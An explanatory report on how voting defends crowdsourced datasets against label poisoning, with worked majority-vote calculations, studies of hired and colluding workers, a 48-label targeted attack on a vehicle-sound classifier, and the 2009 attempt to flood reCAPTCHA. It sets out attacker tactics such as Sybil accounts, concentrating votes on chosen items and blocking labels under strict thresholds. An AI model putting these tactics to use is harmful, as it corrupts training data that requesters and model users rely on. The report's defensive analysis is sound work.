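# Voting defences against poisoned crowdsourced labels

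## How wrong labels get into a crowdsourced dataset and where voting can stop them

Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small pieces and giving them to many people over the internet. In machine learning the job is often labelling, in which people look at photographs, listen to sound clips or read short texts and say which category each belongs to. A computer program, called the model, learns from their labels to categorise new examples. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million labels from about 25,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

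Almost anyone can contribute to a crowdsourced dataset, including people who want its labels to be wrong. Label poisoning means deliberately supplying wrong labels to damage a dataset or a model trained on it. Two defences against it rely on voting. One collects labels for each item from several people and accepts a label only when enough of them agree. The other trains several models on the collected labels and takes a vote among their predictions for each new case. Both require extra labelling or training, and an attacker with enough votes can defeat either.

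### From the worker's screen to the model

An organisation that needs labels (the requester) might post a street photograph showing one vehicle to a crowdsourcing platform, with the question "car, bus or truck?" and a payment of perhaps a few cents. A worker is any person or account that supplies labels, paid or unpaid. When a worker clicks "truck", that click is a vote, which means one worker's label for one item.

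If the requester buys a single vote per photograph, that vote goes straight into the dataset as the label. Commonly, though, several workers see the same photograph, and the requester combines their votes into one label, a step called aggregation. The simplest method is the majority vote, in which the label with the most votes wins. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that majority voting relies on the assumptions that workers are equally reliable and that they err independently of one another. An attacker with several accounts deliberately breaks the independence assumption. A requester also cannot afford to show every item to every worker, so only a few people decide each label, and the result depends heavily on who they are.

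After aggregation, the training program usually receives only the photograph and the label "truck", without the votes. It treats the label as correct whether five workers agreed on it or only two out of three did. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels, right or wrong. A few wrong labels may still affect the model even when most labels are right. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that a deep neural network has enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples while still performing well on the rest.

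### Mistakes, shortcuts and sabotage

Many wrong labels are unintentional. A photograph may be blurred, or a worker may be unable to tell a light truck from a van. In some fields, such as medical diagnosis and sentiment rating, there may be no single right answer.

Careless workers want to be paid for as little effort as possible and have no interest in either improving or harming the dataset. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors hired to bring human judgement to OpenAI's models lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors sent gibberish and wrong information to a programme that the labelling company Scale AI ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024, and that in many cases they were still paid. Scale AI disputes the story.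 Its spokesman, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), said the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

One of Cox's sources, a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies, sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is also the argument for voting, and it holds when a saboteur acts alone.

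Nobody can tell a random click from a malicious one on a single item, but the two can produce different error rates over many items. Someone who clicks at random on a two-way question is right about half the time, whereas a saboteur who knows the right answer can be wrong every time, and several saboteurs can be wrong in the same direction. A voting rule that handles carelessness well may therefore be a poor defence against poisoning.

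The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "poisoning" for any attack on a model during its training stage, including attacks that alter the photographs themselves. A crowd worker can change only the label, which is called label flipping. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is unusable. A targeted attack aims to change the labels or predictions of chosen items or of one chosen class. For example, an attacker might want trucks to be labelled or classified as cars and everything else to stay the same.

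Indiscriminate and targeted attacks differ greatly in how many wrong labels they need. NIST notes that an indiscriminate attack by label flipping may need a large percentage of the labels, and that developers can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning in their standard performance figures. For a targeted attack, an adversary who controls labels needs to insert only several wrong ones. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that careful selection can reduce the number needed for indiscriminate damage as well. In its experiments, flipping 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and chosen flips did substantially more harm than the same number of random flips. But the attacker in these experiments reads the model's parameters at every step of training and picks new labels to flip each time. A crowd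 worker votes before training starts and never sees the model, so this attacker is far better placed than those a labelling platform usually faces.

### What an attacker can control

The malicious share, the fraction of all votes that attackers cast, rises with the number of accounts they control, but it can mislead on its own because it doesn't show whether they vote on the same items. Ten hostile accounts in a crowd of ten thousand are close to harmless if the platform assigns items at random, because they will hardly ever label the same photograph. On Mechanical Turk, however, workers choose their tasks from a list. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar warned in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014) that this freedom allows a group to choose the same task and all give the same response. The platform can assign workers to tasks instead, but this offers less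 protection when few tasks are open, because the same people will keep getting the same items.

The attacker's choice of items matters in indiscriminate attacks too. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi held the total number of flips fixed and compared an attacker who could flip a large fraction of the labels in a small part of the data with one who could flip a smaller fraction in a larger part. The attacker with access to more of the data could do more damage, presumably because they had more labels to choose from.

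Knowing the voting rule also helps an attacker. An attacker who knows that the requester accepts any label with two matching votes will send only two accounts to each item and save the rest for other items. Requesters therefore keep some details secret. Cox quotes an internal document telling the people who check OpenAI's contractors not to explain why they suspect someone of using AI: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for."

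The most common secret of this sort is the control question (often called a gold question), an item with a known answer that the requester mixes in with the others to check a worker. Control questions can expose bad workers even when most workers are bad, but someone has to prepare them in advance, so there are never very many. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that a group of colluding workers can exploit the limited size of the set. Keeping the rest of the system secret doesn't reliably protect it either. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) presents an attack in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones and raise the error on items the attacker chooses. The attack remains effective when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system.

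### How an attacker comes by votes

The easiest way for an attacker to outvote honest workers is to run many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes the ordinary, profit-seeking version, in which one person submits the same answer from several accounts. That answer may be no better than a guess, but honest workers on the same task are then in the minority, and the platform may reject their work in favour of it.

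Identity checks make this harder, but there is a market for accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people try to buy and sell accounts on labelling platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier. Sometimes an attacker may not need to buy one. A former contributor to the Google programme recalled that it "had no authentication at the beginning", according to an Inc. passage reproduced by ArnoldIT. Automation has also become easier. In 2014 Lasecki and colleagues wrote that automated accounts were relatively easy to detect because most tasks needed human understanding. The dismissals that Cox reports suggest that this is now much less of an obstacle.

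In collusion, the accounts belong to different people who agree on what to answer. They may be splitting a profit or acting on a shared grievance. Lasecki and colleagues mention online communities that had already organised attacks on websites and could attack a crowd in the same way. An attacker with neither accomplices nor spare accounts can hire workers from the crowd itself.

Lasecki and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with 1,140 workers, each of whom took part only once. They posted two tasks under different requester names, each paying $0.05. In the target task, workers saw an image of a handwritten word and typed it. The attack task sent workers to the target task, in some conditions with instructions about what to type there. When the attack task included no such instructions and workers only had to report back, 73.8% completed it.

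In the innocent-looking version, the attack task showed workers an ambiguous handwritten "fun" and told them to type "sun". The instruction made no significant difference to their willingness to do the task. 75.0% completed it, and "sun" became the most popular answer. Without the instruction, workers most often guessed "gun", so a majority vote would have got this word wrong even without an attacker. In the openly malicious version, the word was a legible "length", and workers were again told to type "sun". Significantly fewer completed the task. Of those who saw the word, 28% typed "sun" and the rest typed "length".

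More than a quarter of these workers would enter a plainly false answer if a stranger paid them five cents. That is alarming, but a hundred such recruits would cast 28 wrong votes and 72 right ones, so the attacker would have paid to strengthen the correct label. The ambiguous word is more worrying, because there the recruits had no reason to think they were doing harm. Hired votes seem to be most dangerous on the items where honest votes are already weakest. The researchers ran the experiment on one platform, attacked only a task of their own, and did not vary the price, so we don't know how offering a dollar would have changed the results.

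### What 48 labels can do

An attacker who gets only a handful of wrong labels past the vote may still do a lot of damage. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%, or about 260 clips. Dahme then changed the label on 48 truck clips in the training data to "car", which is 0.5% of the whole collection, and left the sound untouched. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while the model trained on clean labels made this mistake with almost none. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

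Overall accuracy stays steady because trucks make up only about 3% of the test recordings, so misclassifying all of them lowers it by at most about three percentage points. A model that classified every recording as a car would still score about 84%. Dahme puts a three-point change within the normal variation between training runs. A requester who checks only overall accuracy will therefore miss the attack, and the rarer the class, the easier the attack is to miss. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal it, provided that the attacker has not also poisoned the test labels.

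The 0.5% figure needs caution because the training data contained only about 182 truck clips, and the attack changed the labels of roughly a quarter of them. The preprint's single author used one small network and three training runs for each poisoning rate, with fewer than eighty truck clips left for testing. The numbers for the heaviest attack are also inconsistent, since it reportedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training data contained. The result shows that a rare class can be fragile, but it does not establish that mislabelling 0.5% of a dataset will ruin a model's performance on a class in general.

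Dahme's attacker is someone with access to the label file, such as an insider or a compromised labelling company, rather than a crowd worker. Voting among workers can't stop someone who edits the file after the vote. It would have made the attack harder if the same 48 labels had come through the crowd. With one vote per clip, the attacker would need 48 votes. With a majority of three, the attacker would need two votes on each clip, or 96 in total, all on clips of the right trucks.

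### Two places for a vote, and three costs

Workers vote on the label for each item before training, to keep wrong labels out of the dataset. Voting works as long as attackers are too few or too scattered to win the vote on the items they target. The requester can require more than a bare majority by setting an acceptance threshold, the number of matching votes a label needs to be accepted.

A vote among models takes place after training. The developer accepts that some wrong labels have got in and trains several models, for instance on separate parts of the data, in the hope that most of them will still predict correctly. NIST lists this among the defences against indiscriminate poisoning. It doesn't require a second vote on any item, and it can in principle work against Dahme's insider too, because it happens after the insider edits the file.

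The most obvious drawback of voting is that it costs more money. At the Mechanical Turk study's rate of five cents per vote, labelling a million photographs costs $50,000 with one vote each and $150,000 with three, so a requester with a fixed budget has to choose between safer labels and more of them. Voting among models takes more computing time instead. Voting also causes delay, because an item has to wait until enough workers have looked at it. This hardly matters for a research dataset, but it matters a great deal for a service that must act on the label the same day.

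The last drawback of a strict threshold is that some items never collect enough matching votes, so the requester must buy more votes, call in an expert or leave the item unlabelled. These items will tend to be the blurred and unusual ones, which a model may already have few examples of. A strict threshold also gives attackers an easier goal. Lasecki and colleagues distinguish manipulation, where attackers want one particular wrong answer and need enough votes to make it win, from disruption, where any wrong answer, or no answer at all, is enough. To disrupt a strict vote, attackers only have to prevent agreement, which they can do without all choosing the same wrong answer.

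## What three, five or nine votes buy: a worked example

A requester has 10,000 photographs to sort into cars and trucks and must decide how many votes to buy for each. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, in *Get Another Label?*, studied how much repeated labelling improves data when every labeller makes mistakes. A simple calculation shows how much less each extra vote helps when attackers give wrong labels on purpose.

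Suppose that honest workers label a photograph correctly nine times in ten, so the honest accuracy *p* is 0.9. Attackers cast a fifth of all votes, so the malicious share *a* is 0.2, and they always give the wrong label. The platform picks the workers for each photograph at random from a large crowd. A vote is right only if it comes from an honest worker who doesn't slip, which happens with probability

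$$q = (1-a)\,p = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) treats majority voting the same way, replacing the workers' different accuracies with their average. The figures for the 10,000 photographs were calculated for this report from these assumptions, not measured. Any figure or formula taken from a study has the study's name beside it.

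### From one vote to nine

With three votes, the majority is right if all three votes are right or if exactly two are. The chance of three right votes is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.373. The chance that two particular workers are right and the third is wrong is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.145, and since any of the three could be the one who is wrong, this contributes 0.435. The total is 0.809. For any odd vote count *k*, the same reasoning gives

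$$P_k = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, q^{\,i}\,(1-q)^{k-i}$$

where *i* is the number of right votes and the term in tall brackets counts the ways to choose which *i* workers are right. The bills below use the five cents per vote that Lasecki and colleagues paid on Mechanical Turk.

| Votes per photograph | Total votes | Bill | Labels right | Wrong labels expected | Extra votes per wrong label removed |
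|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $500 | 72.0% | 2,800 | – |
| 3 | 30,000 | $1,500 | 80.9% | 1,913 | 23 |
| 5 | 50,000 | $2,500 | 86.2% | 1,376 | 37 |
| 7 | 70,000 | $3,500 | 89.8% | 1,016 | 55 |
| 9 | 90,000 | $4,500 | 92.4% | 762 | 79 |

Each further pair of votes costs the same and removes fewer errors. Two new votes can change the result only if the existing votes are one apart and both newcomers side with the minority, and such close results become rarer as votes accumulate. Going from one vote to three corrects 14.5% of the labels and spoils 5.6%, for a net gain of 8.9 percentage points. (A requester who skips the third vote whenever the first two agree gets the same labels for about 2.4 votes per photograph.)

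Without attackers, a single vote would be right 90% of the time, and three votes would raise that to 97.2%. In the poisoned crowd, seven votes fall just short of 90%, and it takes nine to exceed it. If the requester has a cheap way to keep attackers out, that is probably better value than paying for enough votes to outvote them.

Attackers cast at least two of the three votes on only 10.4% of the photographs, yet 19.1% of the labels are wrong. Most of the difference comes from photographs with one attacker and two honest workers. In 19% of these photographs, at least one honest worker makes a mistake, which gives the attacker a majority.

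Careless workers are far easier to outvote than lying ones. If the same fifth of the crowd clicked at random, each vote would be right with probability 0.82, and nine votes would leave about 125 wrong labels instead of 762.

### The breakdown share

Extra votes help only while each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Setting (1 − *a*)*p* equal to one half and solving for *a* gives the breakdown share, the malicious share above which adding votes makes the accepted label less reliable:

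$$a^{*} = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For *p* = 0.9, the breakdown share is 44.4%. The vote count doesn't appear in the formula, so a requester cannot raise the share by buying more votes. The share rises with the accuracy of the honest workers, from 16.7% if they are right 60% of the time to 37.5% if they are right 80% of the time and 50% if they never make a mistake.

| Malicious share | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
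|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 80.9% | 86.2% | 92.4% |
| 40% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
| 44.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 37.9% |

Voting becomes impractical well before extra votes stop helping. At a malicious share of 40%, they still help in principle, but the requester would need roughly 250 votes per photograph to get 90% of the labels right.

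*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a limit that leads to the same number. In its model, each voter copies an outside "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. A large enough group still finds the right answer if the probability of copying is below Δp/(Δp + 1), where Δp is the probability that a voter judging alone picks the right option minus the probability that they pick any particular wrong one. With two classes and *p* = 0.9, Δp is 0.8 and the limit is 0.8/1.8, or 44.4%. The limits match because attackers who always vote wrong behave exactly like voters copying a leader who is always wrong.

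With ten classes, Karge's formula puts the limit on the malicious share of the example's crowd at 47.1% if the attackers all pick the same wrong class. A careless reading of other theory can make voting look much safer. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that, as the number of workers grows, the most popular label becomes the right one if the workers' average accuracy exceeds 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of classes. For ten classes that threshold is 10%, which the example's crowd would still reach with a malicious share of nearly 89%. But the proof assumes that wrong votes scatter evenly over the nine wrong classes, and attackers who agree on one wrong class need far fewer votes.

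*Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) reports a collapse of this kind in simulations with 20 artificial labels for each item in five standard datasets. Majority voting got at least 98% of the items right when fewer than 30% of the labellers were random or malicious, and between 3% and 11% when more than 70% were. Between those limits, it averaged 65% to 72%, but this range includes crowds on both sides of the collapse, so the average describes few of them well.

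A requester can't tell from the votes alone which side of the breakdown a crowd is on. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, point out that the votes would follow the same pattern if every true label were the opposite and every worker were wrong exactly as often as they are now right. The requester needs outside knowledge, such as control questions, to tell the two cases apart. For most of its analysis, the paper assumes that the worst workers guess at random, citing observations of real platforms. Such a crowd has no breakdown share, because guessing never pulls average accuracy below one half. The assumption may fit bored workers, but it leaves out anyone who deliberately poisons the data.

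### Getting every label right

Nine votes leave hundreds of wrong labels in the example, and a requester might want none. A standard tool for this kind of question is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, use it to bound the chance that a majority vote is wrong:

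$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le 2\,e^{-k(1-2\eta)^2/2}$$

Here η is the average error rate of the votes, which is 0.28 in the example. The bound is useless for small numbers of votes. With seven votes or fewer it exceeds 100%, and with nine it guarantees only that the error is below 84%, when the exact figure is 7.6%.

The bound is more useful for showing how the number of votes needed grows as conditions worsen. That number grows with the inverse square of 1 − 2η, which measures how far the crowd is from random guessing. Raising the malicious share from 20% to 40% shrinks this quantity from 0.44 to 0.08, so the same guarantee takes about 30 times as many votes. The size of the dataset matters much less. For a 95% chance that every label is right, the bound requires 134 votes per photograph for 10,000 photographs (the exact sum gives about 90) and 181 for a million.

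At five cents each, 134 votes on every photograph would cost $67,000. Heinecke and Reyzin conclude that labelling a whole dataset this way isn't prudent. Instead, they take majority votes on a small subset, use the results to find the most accurate workers, and have those workers label the rest. This is sensible unless attackers label accurately until they have been chosen.

### Condorcet's assumptions

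All these calculations are based on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, when an odd number of people vote between two options, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that likelihood approaches certainty. Karge lists the assumptions: voters are equally accurate, each is right more often than wrong, they vote independently, and each picks exactly one of exactly two options.

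A crowd with attackers in it violates the assumption of equal accuracy, since the attackers are never right. Random assignment largely fixes this, because every vote has the same 72% chance of being right before anyone knows who will cast it. Even when voters differ in accuracy, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows, under mild conditions, if the votes are independent and the average accuracy is above one half, according to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). But adding less accurate voters can make the majority less accurate. Three workers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time. Adding two who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 94.3%, although both are better than chance.

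Independence is harder to do without. Honest workers' errors are not independent when the same photograph misleads them, as with the workers who read an ambiguous handwritten "fun" as "gun". If one photograph in ten misleads most honest workers, buying more votes can't push accuracy much beyond 90%, even without an attacker. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue more generally that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises. They defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

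Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes can cost. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

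$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation couldn't raise it above about 2.6. Kohli took a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most, so the loss may be smaller on easier work. The figures for human annotators were better, between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, but people weren't independent either. Workers who pass their tasks to chatbots, as some of OpenAI's contractors did, could make a human crowd behave more like Kohli's panel.

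### When attackers choose the photographs

The attackers in the example all lie in the same direction, but the votes on each photograph are independent because the platform decides at random who sees it. If workers chose their own tasks instead, attackers with 20% of the votes could concentrate them. With three votes per photograph, they would have 6,000 votes and could put two on each of 3,000 photographs. All 3,000 labels would be wrong, as would about 200 others on which most of the honest voters made a mistake.

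| Votes per photograph | Labels right, attackers spread at random | Labels right, attackers concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 66.1% |
| 9 | 92.4% | 63.9% |

Even when the share of attackers in a crowd is far below the breakdown share, the crowd's labels can get worse with every added vote, because attackers need a smaller share of the votes to mislabel each photograph. With three votes per photograph they need two, or 67%, but with nine they need only five, or about 56%.

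These figures assume that attackers keep their 20% share as the requester buys more votes, so they cast 2,000 votes when each photograph gets one vote and 18,000 when each gets nine. That is plausible if they can open new accounts at will. Extra votes protect the dataset only if honest workers cast most of them. An attacker limited to 2,000 votes, for example, could spoil 2,000 photographs under a single vote, 1,000 under a majority of three and 400 under a majority of nine.

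Under random assignment, attackers with a 20% share have a 10.4% chance of an outright majority on any given photograph with three votes, and a 2.0% chance with nine. If their share is 1%, three votes cut the chance to 0.03%. Three votes are therefore well worth collecting against a small group of attackers who can't choose their tasks.

### Stricter thresholds

A requester who has paid for nine votes also knows how they split, which the overall accuracy of 92.4% does not take into account. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that, for independent voters of equal accuracy, confidence in the majority depends only on how many votes it leads by. In its example, 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct decision 93.8% of the time, but after an 8–6 split the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. In the photograph example,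 a 5–4 majority is right 72% of the time, the same as a single vote. A 3–0 majority and a 6–3 majority are both right 94.4% of the time, although the 6–3 result takes three times as many hours of honest work.

This is the argument for requiring more than a bare majority to accept a label, and for stopping vote collection once one label has a clear lead.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports the trade-off on real data, using three automated classifiers that identify members of the public among speakers at city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, meaning that 93.0% of the speakers they labelled as public really were. Accepting the label from either of two classifiers gave the highest recall, finding 85.4% of the public speakers. A majority vote of all three gave the best balance and was right in 87.7% of cases, one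 percentage point better than the best single classifier. All three ran on the same underlying model, and independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%, so most of the potential gain from voting was missing.

Suppose the requester in the photograph example buys five votes per photograph and accepts a label only if at least *t* of them match. If attackers are distributed randomly across the photographs, setting *t* to four cuts wrong labels from 13.8% of the dataset to 2.4%, but leaves two in five photographs without a label.

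An attacker who can choose a photograph has two ways to do harm. Assume for simplicity that the honest workers all label it correctly. To insert a false label, the attacker must supply all *t* matching votes. To block the true label, the attacker must leave fewer than *t* places for honest workers, which takes *k* − *t* + 1 votes. The two numbers always add up to *k* + 1:

$$t + (k - t + 1) = k + 1$$

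| Rule | Right label accepted | Wrong label accepted | No label | Votes to insert a false label | Votes to block the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 57.0% | 2.4% | 40.6% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 19.3% | 0.2% | 80.5% | 5 | 1 |

The percentages are for attackers spread at random with a 20% share, and the last two columns are for an attacker who picks the photograph. Each one-vote increase in the threshold means the attacker needs one more vote to insert a false label and one fewer to block the true one. Only collecting more votes makes both harder. Honest mistakes help the attacker here too. Under the four-of-five rule, a single malicious vote blocks the true label about 34% of the time, because it takes only one mistake among the four honest workers.

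Unanimity suits a requester who has enough photographs to discard the disputed ones, but it is a poor choice for a rare class. Dahme's training data contained about 182 truck recordings. Under a five-of-five rule, an attacker could keep them all out of the dataset with 182 votes, while relabelling them all as cars would take 910. Dahme tested relabelling and not removal, but a model trained without truck recordings has little chance of recognising a truck.

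### What each side pays

The requester doesn't know which photographs an attacker will target, so they have to buy *k* votes on every photograph. The attacker needs a majority, (*k* + 1)/2 votes, on each targeted photograph. If the attacker targets 48 photographs, raising *k* from three to nine increases the votes they need from 96 to 240. The requester then has to buy 90,000 votes instead of 30,000, which costs another $3,000.

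If each account can vote once per photograph and workers choose their own tasks, the attacker needs only three more accounts to cast the extra 144 votes. Two accounts were enough for all 48 photographs with three votes each, and five are enough with nine. The attacker may also make money, because workers on paid platforms earn a fee for each label. At a malicious share of 20%, $900 of the $4,500 bill for nine votes per photograph goes to the attacker.

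The requester is much better off when the attack is indiscriminate than when attackers choose their photographs. To make 3,000 of the 10,000 labels wrong under a majority of three, attackers who choose must cast 6,000 votes, or one in five of those the requester buys. Under a majority of nine, they must cast 15,000, or one in six.

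## reCAPTCHA: a threshold of 2.5 votes and the 2009 attempt to flood it

When a platform assigns items at random, attackers can mislabel an item only if enough of them happen to receive it. In April 2009 a group of pranksters planned to flood reCAPTCHA, which assigned items this way, with wrong answers. The service had visitors to thousands of websites transcribe old books and newspapers one word at a time.

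A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, typically distorted letters to type, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day and set out to use that effort. Their puzzles showed scanned words that computers had failed to read. The answers first helped correct the digitised archive of The New York Times and later, NDTV reported, the text of Google Books.

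### From a scanned page to an accepted word

Two text-recognition programs read each page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. At least one program misread about 96% of the suspicious words, while both correctly read 99.74% of the rest. The system sent only the suspicious words, about a quarter of a typical book, to people.

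A visitor saw two distorted words in random order. One was a suspicious word, whose spelling was still unknown, and the other was a control word, for which the system already had an answer. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system recorded their reading of the suspicious word as one vote. Otherwise it ignored that reading.

Each person's reading counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote. The system accepted the leading spelling once it had at least 2.5 votes, so two people and one program were enough if they all agreed. If neither program agreed with the two people, a third person had to. One person and both programs made only two votes, so every accepted word needed at least two people. When people disagreed, the system showed the word to more of them. A visitor who couldn't read the words could ask for a new pair, and after six such requests without an accepted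 spelling, the system discarded the word as unreadable.

The crowd also supplied the control words. If the first three people gave the same spelling and it matched neither program's reading, the word became a control word for later visitors. The stock grew this way to more than 100,000 different words, all hard for computers to read. If attackers got a false spelling accepted this way, it would corrupt one word in a book, and the system would also then reject visitors who read that word correctly and admit those who typed the false spelling.

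### Cost and accuracy

Von Ahn and colleagues report that 67.87% of words needed only two human responses, 17.86% needed three, 7.10% four, 3.11% five, and 4.06% six or more, including the discarded words. Counting everything in the last group as exactly six gives a lower bound on the average:

$$2(0.6787)+3(0.1786)+4(0.0710)+5(0.0311)+6(0.0406)\approx 2.58$$

The first-year totals are consistent with this bound. People solved more than 1.2 billion puzzles to decipher about 440 million words, or roughly 2.7 puzzles per word. A magazine article quoted by Overland (2009) gives a higher average of about four people per word, perhaps because responses were counted differently or because the developers had tightened the rule by then.

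At five cents a vote, 2.6 votes would cost about 13 cents per word. reCAPTCHA paid its workers nothing, because they had to solve a puzzle anyway, and the second word took them no extra time. In a test with two groups of 1,000 people, they averaged 13.06 seconds on a reCAPTCHA and 13.51 seconds on a conventional puzzle. When votes are free, the main drawback of a stricter threshold is that each word takes longer to finish.

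The team compared the system's output with professional transcriptions of 50 New York Times articles dated between 1860 and 1970. The system got 99.1% of the 24,080 words right, with 216 errors, while one of the text-recognition programs alone got 83.5%. The professionals had originally made 189 errors.

The 99.1% includes words that the programs read without help, and the team corrected some predictable human mistakes after the voting, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the votes alone. If a quarter of the words went to visitors and all 216 errors were among them, about 96% of those words were right. The true figure was probably higher, since the most common errors arose when the programs divided the page into words wrongly. These results came from ordinary visitors, so they don't show how well the rule would work against attackers.

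### Why the designers thought poisoning was infeasible

In a note to the 2008 paper, von Ahn and colleagues consider an attacker who submits large quantities of bogus answers to get false control words into the database. Three answers to the same unknown word would have to match, and each would have to come with the correct answer to a different control word. A program that picked its answers at random from 100,000 words would pass all three controls with probability

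$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^3=\frac{1}{10^{15}}$$

Their conclusion that the attack is infeasible holds for a program that guesses, but a person can read the control word, type it correctly and lie about the other one. Visitors solved 96.1% of all puzzles, so three people who read as well as the average visitor would all pass about 89% of the time. The control word forces such attackers to type by hand but does little else to stop them. To poison a label, three of them also have to receive the same unknown word, and the note gives no estimate of how likely that is.

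The random order of the two words gave some protection, because an attacker who mistook the unknown word for the control word would fail the puzzle. This protection was weak if people could tell the words apart.

### The plan to flood the database

In spring 2009, Time magazine ran an online poll to choose the world's most influential person. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, wrote programs that voted for the site's founder, known as moot. They also ordered the other candidates so that the first letters of the leading names spelled a private joke. Around 17 April, Time blocked the programs by adding reCAPTCHA to the poll. Within a couple of hours, other people's votes had scrambled the message, according to Music Machinery's *The Time Empire Strikes Back* (2009).

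According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, a later post on the same blog, the group next tried to write software that could read the puzzles, but failed. Then they worked out that one of the two words was a control word, usually the easier one to read. They planned to type that word correctly and enter the same obscene word for every unknown one. If they did this many thousands of times, they reasoned, the obscene word would become the accepted label for a large share of the images, and their programs could get back into the poll by typing it every time. They also liked the idea that the word would turn up in digitised books for years.

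As the end of the poll approached, the group began voting by hand. About a dozen people, with some outside help, reached a peak of 200 votes a minute, and some of them spent more than 40 hours voting. The project's developers estimated that about 200,000 puzzles were typed in total. Nobody knows how many of these contained the obscene word, but the number may be small because the group advised voters to save time by typing only the control word. When both words looked equally real, it advised them to type both, which helped to transcribe a book.

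### The odds of three attackers meeting

Luis von Ahn, who led the project, told Music Machinery that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million puzzles a week and sent each word to several random users. He said the attackers would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to get "any traction".

Suppose all 200,000 puzzles contained the same wrong word and the group typed them in a single week. The malicious share *a* would be 200,000 out of 400 million, or 0.05%. Neither program would have read the scanned word as the obscene one, so the attackers needed three human votes. The chance that the first three people to see a given word are all attackers is *a*³, the last term of the binomial sum for three votes. At 2.6 responses per word, 400 million puzzles are enough for about 154 million words.

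| Puzzles typed by attackers | Malicious share | Chance that three attackers meet on a given word | Words expected to be mislabelled in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 8 billion | 0.02 |
| 20 million | 5% | 1 in 8,000 | about 19,000 |

With 200,000 answers, the attackers would probably not have mislabelled a single word. The chance of mislabelling a word grows with the cube of the malicious share of answers, so a hundred times as many answers would have produced a million times as many mislabelled words. Von Ahn's estimate of what the attackers needed therefore looks reasonable. But even 19,000 mislabelled words would have been only about 0.01% of the week's output, far below the system's 0.9% error rate without an attack.

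The weekly average does not show bursts of activity, which help the attackers. At their peak, they cast 200 of about 40,000 votes a minute, or 0.5%. Typing all 200,000 answers at that rate would have taken about 17 hours. If they had done so, and each word shown in those hours had received all its votes within them, the expected number of mislabelled words would have been about two.

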